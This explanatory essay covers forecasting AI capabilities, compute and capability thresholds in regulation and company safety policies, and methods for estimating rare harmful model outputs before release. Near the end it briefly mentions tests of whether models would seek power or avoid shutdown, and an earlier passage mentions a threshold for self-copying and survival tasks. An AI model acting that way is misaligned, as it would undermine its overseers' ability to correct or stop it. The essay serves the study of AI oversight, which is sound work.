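Some respondents had newer information than the second column suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was open. Most respondents were also unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Still, those with shorter timelines were no more accurate than the rest.

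The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and growth in compute was mostly on pace.

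The 65% figure depends on how the team combined its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the team averaged within categories first. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%. The scenario was not a pure median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of its writers, says they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing.

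Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, and some have predicted much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another person's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. An analysis from the funder Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. The famous underestimates concern language models on academic tests in 2022, when prompting and training methods for such tests were improving quickly.

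### Why knowing the budget is not enough

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast estimated when developers would be able to afford the compute for very advanced AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says she came close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy. But he says she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes a given amount of compute go 3.7 times as far and the second 243 times, a difference too large for an accurate investment forecast to make up for.

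Outsiders also lack the data to relate compute to ability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records were insufficient without strong additional assumptions. Of the 62 systems he selected, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026, had no public compute estimate. All 35 systems with openly available parameters had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon.

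Changes in the tests also complicate forecasts. Seven systems had results on both METR's original set of tasks and its January 2026 revision. Costa found that a doubling of the horizon on the original corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the revision (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). A trend that doubled every seven months on the original would therefore double about every six months on the revision, even with the same models. Seven systems are too few for a firm estimate, but a forecaster who joins the two series without adjustment may mistake a new test for faster progress.

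### Extending a trend over time

Developers announce release dates but keep compute figures secret, so most forecasters extend trends over time rather than compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested ways of doing this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their main method has four steps.

1. Pick out the frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten.
2. Fit a straight line relating these models' general ability to their release dates.
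3. Fit an S-shaped curve relating general ability to scores on the benchmark of interest, using all models.
4. Extend the line to a future date and use the curve to convert the predicted ability into a score.

They measured general ability with the first of the combined scores from principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues had used, and separately with the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also tried replacing the release date with training compute, and predicting scores directly without a measure of general ability.

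A back-test of the methods sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. It fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, for frontier models on six benchmarks.

| Measure of general ability | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
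| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects more compute and also better algorithms, which a measure of compute alone would miss. However, some test periods were only two months long, and few models were on the frontier, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts over several years would be.

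The researchers then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026, using Elo ratings because they were available for more models. Epoch AI's survey reports results for the end of 2025, which we can compare with these forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified they predicted 87% with the best available prompts and tools, about 6 points too high. For Cybench they predicted 66%, which was 16 points too low but slightly closer than the survey's median forecast. For RE-Bench they predicted 0.73, far below the result of 1.13, though that result covers only five of the seven tasks.

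Part of the error on RE-Bench came from a change in how developers improved models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that got better through pretraining, and warned that reasoning models might progress faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes that trends continue and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

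They were more honest about the uncertainty when they forecast a date. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score about a year before their best guess, but within the interval. An interval of nearly eight years is hard to plan around, but they didn't know enough to justify a narrower one.

### How uncertainty about difficulty becomes uncertainty about dates

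As an example with invented numbers, suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on a general index like Epoch AI's, and the best model now scores 150. A forecaster wants to know when a model will solve half of a new set of tasks, and thinks this will happen at a score of 165, give or take 8 points. The best guess is a year from now, give or take about six months, since a gain of 8 points takes 8/15 of a year.

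Now suppose early results narrow the index value to 165, give or take 2 points. At the same rate of progress, 2 points take 2/15 of a year, so the date is uncertain by only about seven weeks either way.

We can use the S-curve behind the index to check whether early scores could help this much. If a model scores 5% on a benchmark, the curve implies that models will solve half the tasks once they are ln(19)/α points higher on the index, where α is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 0.21, which Epoch AI found for ARC-AGI, that is 14 points. If a model at 151 solves 5 tasks out of 100, we would therefore expect models to solve half of them at 165, with a standard error of about 2.2 points from the small number of tasks.

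But the forecaster has to know the slope. If it were 0.08, the value for WeirdML, the same score would put the halfway mark 37 points ahead, nearly two and a half years away. One early score therefore narrows the date much less than in the example, unless similar benchmarks give a good idea of the slope. Estimating the slope from the benchmark itself requires scores from several models of different strength.

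Estimates of a benchmark's difficulty made before models succeed on it are probably also biased. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who trusts these estimates will tend to expect success too late.

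The pace of progress is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for it runs from about 18% below their central estimate to 22% above. In the invented example, a gain of 15 points would therefore take between 10 and 15 months, and a gain of 45 points, which is three years of progress at the central rate, between 30 and 44 months. Uncertainty about the pace matters less than uncertainty about difficulty for tasks that models are about to solve, but at least as much for distant ones.

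### Some practical rules

The safest use of a trend is to forecast an aggregate, such as an index, and to give an interval. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends over all 38 questions with known outcomes. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The interval should allow for a change in pace as well as scatter around the trend line, since trends have changed pace before.

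For a single ability, it is better to spread probability over possible dates than to predict a score on a given day. The best MATH score on 30 June 2022 would be about 7% or about 50%, depending on whether one model had come out by then, so a forecast of 12.7% matched neither outcome. Lifland, who took part, commented that he would probably have given high scores more weight if the software had let him combine several distributions. The distribution over dates should usually have a longer tail on the late side, as all of Pimpale's did, because an obstacle can delay success for years, but success cannot come earlier than today.

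A forecaster should make a new forecast as soon as a model scores above zero (or above chance, on a multiple-choice test). The forecaster should first check that the success is genuine and find out whether it came from a better model or a better way of running one. Waiting for an annual update can be too slow. On LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction, according to a reader of Steinhardt's first review. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast of METR's time horizon, made in mid-January for the whole year, that seemed clearly too low by early March.

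Forecasters should also assign some probability to important abilities that are not on their list. Nobody can calculate the right amount, but past lists give some guidance. If, say, last year's list missed three of the ten new abilities that mattered most, a forecaster should expect this year's list to miss a similar share. Steinhardt drew a related lesson from his own MATH forecast. He had listed most of the ways scores might improve but forgot that larger models would also train on more text, and he concluded that forecasters should allow for "other" causes.

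### Being able to do a task and being useful at it

A common objection is that dates like these matter little to the economy. Companies cannot rely on a model that does a job correctly one time in twenty, and even a reliable model has to fit into the way people work. Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can therefore disagree by decades about other developments in AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil expects advanced AI much later than Lifland does, largely because he thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to progress towards it.

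At 15 index points a year, going from 5% to 90% would take about 20 months on ARC-AGI but more than four years on WeirdML. Even a model that scores 90% on a benchmark may not do as well on real tasks, which are messier. RE-Bench, for instance, gives quick feedback and rarely requires work on several things at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The AI Futures Project found that AI was helping with software research less than its scenario had forecast, partly because the project had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

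This is a good reason not to treat the date of the first success on a test as the date of an economic effect, but it doesn't imply that economic effects will be slow. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even if they had started from the correct figure and assumed that revenue would triple, which was at the upper end of what many of them assumed, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

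## What does the split mean for oversight?

Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable returns encourage companies to build and release larger models, while unpredictable abilities make the consequences hard to foresee. Regulators and safety teams therefore have to decide when to demand extra care without knowing exactly what they are guarding against.

### Why companies build models they cannot fully predict

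A scaling law lets a company invest a known sum for a fairly predictable return, whereas most speculative research requires an open-ended sum and has an uncertain result. A search company, for instance, earns money on the average over all queries, so it does not need to know which ones a new model will answer better, but a better average does not help a person harmed by one bad answer.

Scientific curiosity and prestige add to the incentive. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, organizations in China, Israel, South Korea, the UK and the US announced a cluster of models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters. The timing fits the argument, though ordinary competition could also explain it. Returns are less predictable than loss, as OpenAI found with the discontinued GPT-4.5. Some harms are predictable, such as the toxicity of a model's output, which rose smoothly with the model's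 size in Ganguli's experiments.

The team proposed five remedies in 2022:

- Governments should give academic researchers cheap access to large computers.
- Developers should red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and publish their methods.
- Companies should try new forms of oversight, such as board members who represent civil society, while governments support audits and turn good practice into law.
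- Funders should pay for better evaluation tools, including some that search for abilities nobody has listed.
- Researchers should study how common abrupt jumps are and whether anything gives warning of them.

Most of these now exist in some form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists red-teaming and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) among the company's protections. The EU has a law on general-purpose models, and METR and AISI test leading models as outside evaluators. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare, which agrees with the later count of one in three on BIG-Bench. Evaluation tools have improved mainly for abilities that people have already named.

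Academic researchers still have less access to compute than the developers of leading models. In 2022, training a leading model cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, far less than the $5 billion it cost to build the Large Hadron Collider. Leading models now cost far more than they did in 2022, and even the largest of the Delphi models that Stanford researchers tested with hints used only about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

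### Compute thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

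*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, so it can put security in place before there is a model to steal. Outsiders can check the figure too. One A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 1,000 of them for a year. A cloud company would notice that without seeing the model or its data. Because compute also tracks cost, a threshold leaves most small companies out of scope.

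Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with abilities, and abilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They therefore want the compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and a model's safeguards to be chosen mostly on the basis of the test results. A developer could take some precautions immediately and drop them later if they proved unnecessary.

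*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. No government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and forecasters could not justify either number, because they are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Policymakers need precise forecasts over long periods, where scaling laws are least reliable. Fixed limits work for quantities such as birth weight, whose distribution barely changes from year to year, but the relation between compute and ability keeps shifting. Hooker points to Aya 23, which easily outperformed BLOOM with 8 billion parameters to BLOOM's 176 billion.

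That comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts parameters, not compute. Training a small model on enough text can take a lot of compute. The general point about efficiency is still sound. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

Hooker would instead examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures of risk. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but if 30% of a year's models were dangerous, an audit of the top 10% would miss at least two-thirds of them. Developers also could not use the ranking to decide on security before training, because they would not yet know where their models would rank.

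How regulators count compute also matters. By the standard approximation, DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, about 3% below the EU threshold. The approximation is not accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on. According to a recital in the AI Act, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That reason has weakened as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

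A model can also become more capable without crossing the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists longer reasoning, repeated attempts and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, as ways to do this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute during use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. This has limits, because a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, notes that distillation may not exempt a developer from the EU rules, because the Act also lets regulators classify models by benchmarks and other indicators.

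How much these faults matter depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a registration rule does little harm if it covers the wrong company, because that company only has to do some paperwork. A ban on release would need much better evidence. A compute threshold is therefore still useful as a first filter despite most of Hooker's objections, but the small models it misses remain a problem.

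### Capability thresholds

A rule based on what a model can do is more closely tied to the danger. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) set such rules by defining AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a level.

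To allow for hidden abilities, Anthropic also counted anything a model could do after further training and better prompting that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This covers methods such as the prompts that brought out chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3. It would not cover an ability that needs a long reinforcement-learning run, so the company would have to test again after one.

Applying a capability threshold requires a test and a model to run it on. Biosafety officers can name the organisms that belong in their highest category, but Anthropic had to write rules for systems nobody had built. It put off defining its fourth safety level until it was about to train models at the third. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it still cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

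One of the 2026 thresholds, for AI systems that automate research, uses an aggregate measure, which should be easier to track than a single skill. One way to meet it is for overall capability to improve twice as fast, plausibly because of that automation. In Anthropic's example, a year's progress would go from the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute to the equivalent of an 81-fold increase.

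Even this is hard to apply, because METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the pace of progress there has doubled. The policy's comparison is also stricter than METR's, because it takes into account the fastest extended progress seen before AI contributed much.

### How often to test

A capability threshold can also fail if a model passes it between two tests. GPT-3 shows how quickly this can happen: accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between two models 14-fold apart in compute. Suppose performance on a dangerous skill rises equally fast along an S-shaped curve, and a model scores 1% on the first test. The next scores depend on how much compute grows between tests.

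| Growth in compute between tests | Scores at successive tests |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1%, 7%, 36%, 81% |
| 14-fold | 1%, 32%, 96% |
| 100-fold | 1%, 89% |

If a company tested its model after every fourfold increase in compute, it would get at least one clear warning before the model succeeded half the time. If it tested only after hundredfold increases, which used to separate one numbered GPT model from the next, it would get no warning unless it took a 1% success rate seriously. Frequent tests cannot warn of a skill that really appears all at once, but they do limit how long the skill goes unnoticed.

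Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold step but extended the second interval to six months. Unlike an interval in months, the fourfold step brings tests closer together when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold step takes about seven and a half months. At 81-fold a year, it takes less than four months.

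In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it calls a "comprehensive rewrite". The company now publishes safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models together. It used to promise that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it no longer does. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still makes some commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

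Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The change also makes testing less useful as a safeguard. Under the old policy, the company had to stop if a test result was bad and its protections were inadequate. Now more depends on its judgement at the time. This matters outside Anthropic too, because company frameworks like this one served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

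### OpenAI's cyber designations

In 2026, OpenAI used capability thresholds for hacking skills when its evidence was incomplete. Its framework has a "High" level for cyber abilities and a "Critical" level above it. In February, according to its system card for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a release as High for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical. Reuters reported that it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated the model Critical.

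A company that waited for proof would have worked on Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks in August. Acting earlier makes sense when a missed danger does much more harm than an unnecessary precaution. If *C* is the loss from taking the precaution, and *H* is the loss from going without it when the model is dangerous, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*H*. If *H* is 50 times *C*, that threshold is 2%.

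But "cannot rule out" is only as informative as the tests behind it. A company with poor tests can rule out very little, so it would either take precautions with every model or stop taking its own warnings seriously. The case is also no evidence that OpenAI could have forecast Astra's skills before training, since the company raised the alarm about a model that already existed. AISI's trend for cyber tasks would have given outsiders some warning of rapid progress, but models had already exceeded that trend by the spring.

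### Estimating rare behaviour before release

A test can also be too small to reveal a danger. A company may try a few thousand prompts before release, while users send billions afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses results from the smaller scale to estimate what will happen at the larger one.

For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model will respond with a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For most prompts this probability is tiny, and most of the risk often comes from a few prompts at the top. If *p* is the probability for one prompt, its score is

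ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Statistical theory suggests that the top score in a large sample often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. PassUntil, the repeated-sampling method described earlier, uses the same double logarithm to extend success rates to larger models.

Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability has halved from 8 to 4, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 1%, and one in 100,000 at least 10%. A test that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

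Small probabilities also add up. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 39%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. They had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computing than generating thousands of answers.

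The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the share was 86%. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false reassurance.

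The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that such an error would make little practical difference, but a company deciding whether to release a model would want to know which forecasts to trust.

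In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, although a model's answers may not reflect what it would do in practice.

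The largest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover six. The researchers expect the method to work over that range but have not shown that it does. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas attackers change their approach when one fails. The method forecasts what a finished model will do when many people use it, so it cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do.

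### Safety margins or better measurement?

If even developers cannot foresee what a model will do, one cautious response is for them to strengthen safeguards well before it reaches a dangerous level of capability, release it in stages and keep monitoring it afterwards. The best evidence for this approach comes from abilities that appeared without a larger model, such as GPT-3's chain-of-thought reasoning and the Qwen3 model's gains on BoxNet. A threshold for pretraining compute would not have detected either change.

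Others put more weight on how abilities are measured. If a scoring rule makes steady progress look like a jump, a regulator who reacts to the jump is reacting to how the test is scored, and claims of emergence are a poor basis for rules. The experiments on GPT-3's arithmetic and the hinting method of van Adrichem and colleagues support this view, but Du and colleagues found a threshold even under continuous scores, which counts against it.

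Researchers have tested their forecasting methods mainly on ordinary benchmarks, so there is little evidence yet that measurement can help predict dangerous abilities. A score that rises smoothly can also understate the practical change, since an exploit that nearly works is of little use to an attacker.

Safety margins are justified even when abilities improve smoothly, because a skill can still end up well ahead of the forecast, as happened with Pimpale and colleagues' prediction for the Cybench hacking benchmark. A margin has to be at least as wide as the usual forecasting error, so better measurement would let developers narrow it. It also makes sense to test more often, because gains can be abrupt, and to keep watching models after release, because they may have abilities that nobody thought to look for.

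Staged release can improve the measurements. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could track the riskiest prompts as people use a model, update the forecast continually and estimate how much longer the release can continue at low risk. Prompts from real users would also be more representative than ones written by another model. But the developer would still have to decide which behaviour to look for, and someone would have to notice any other behaviour that mattered.
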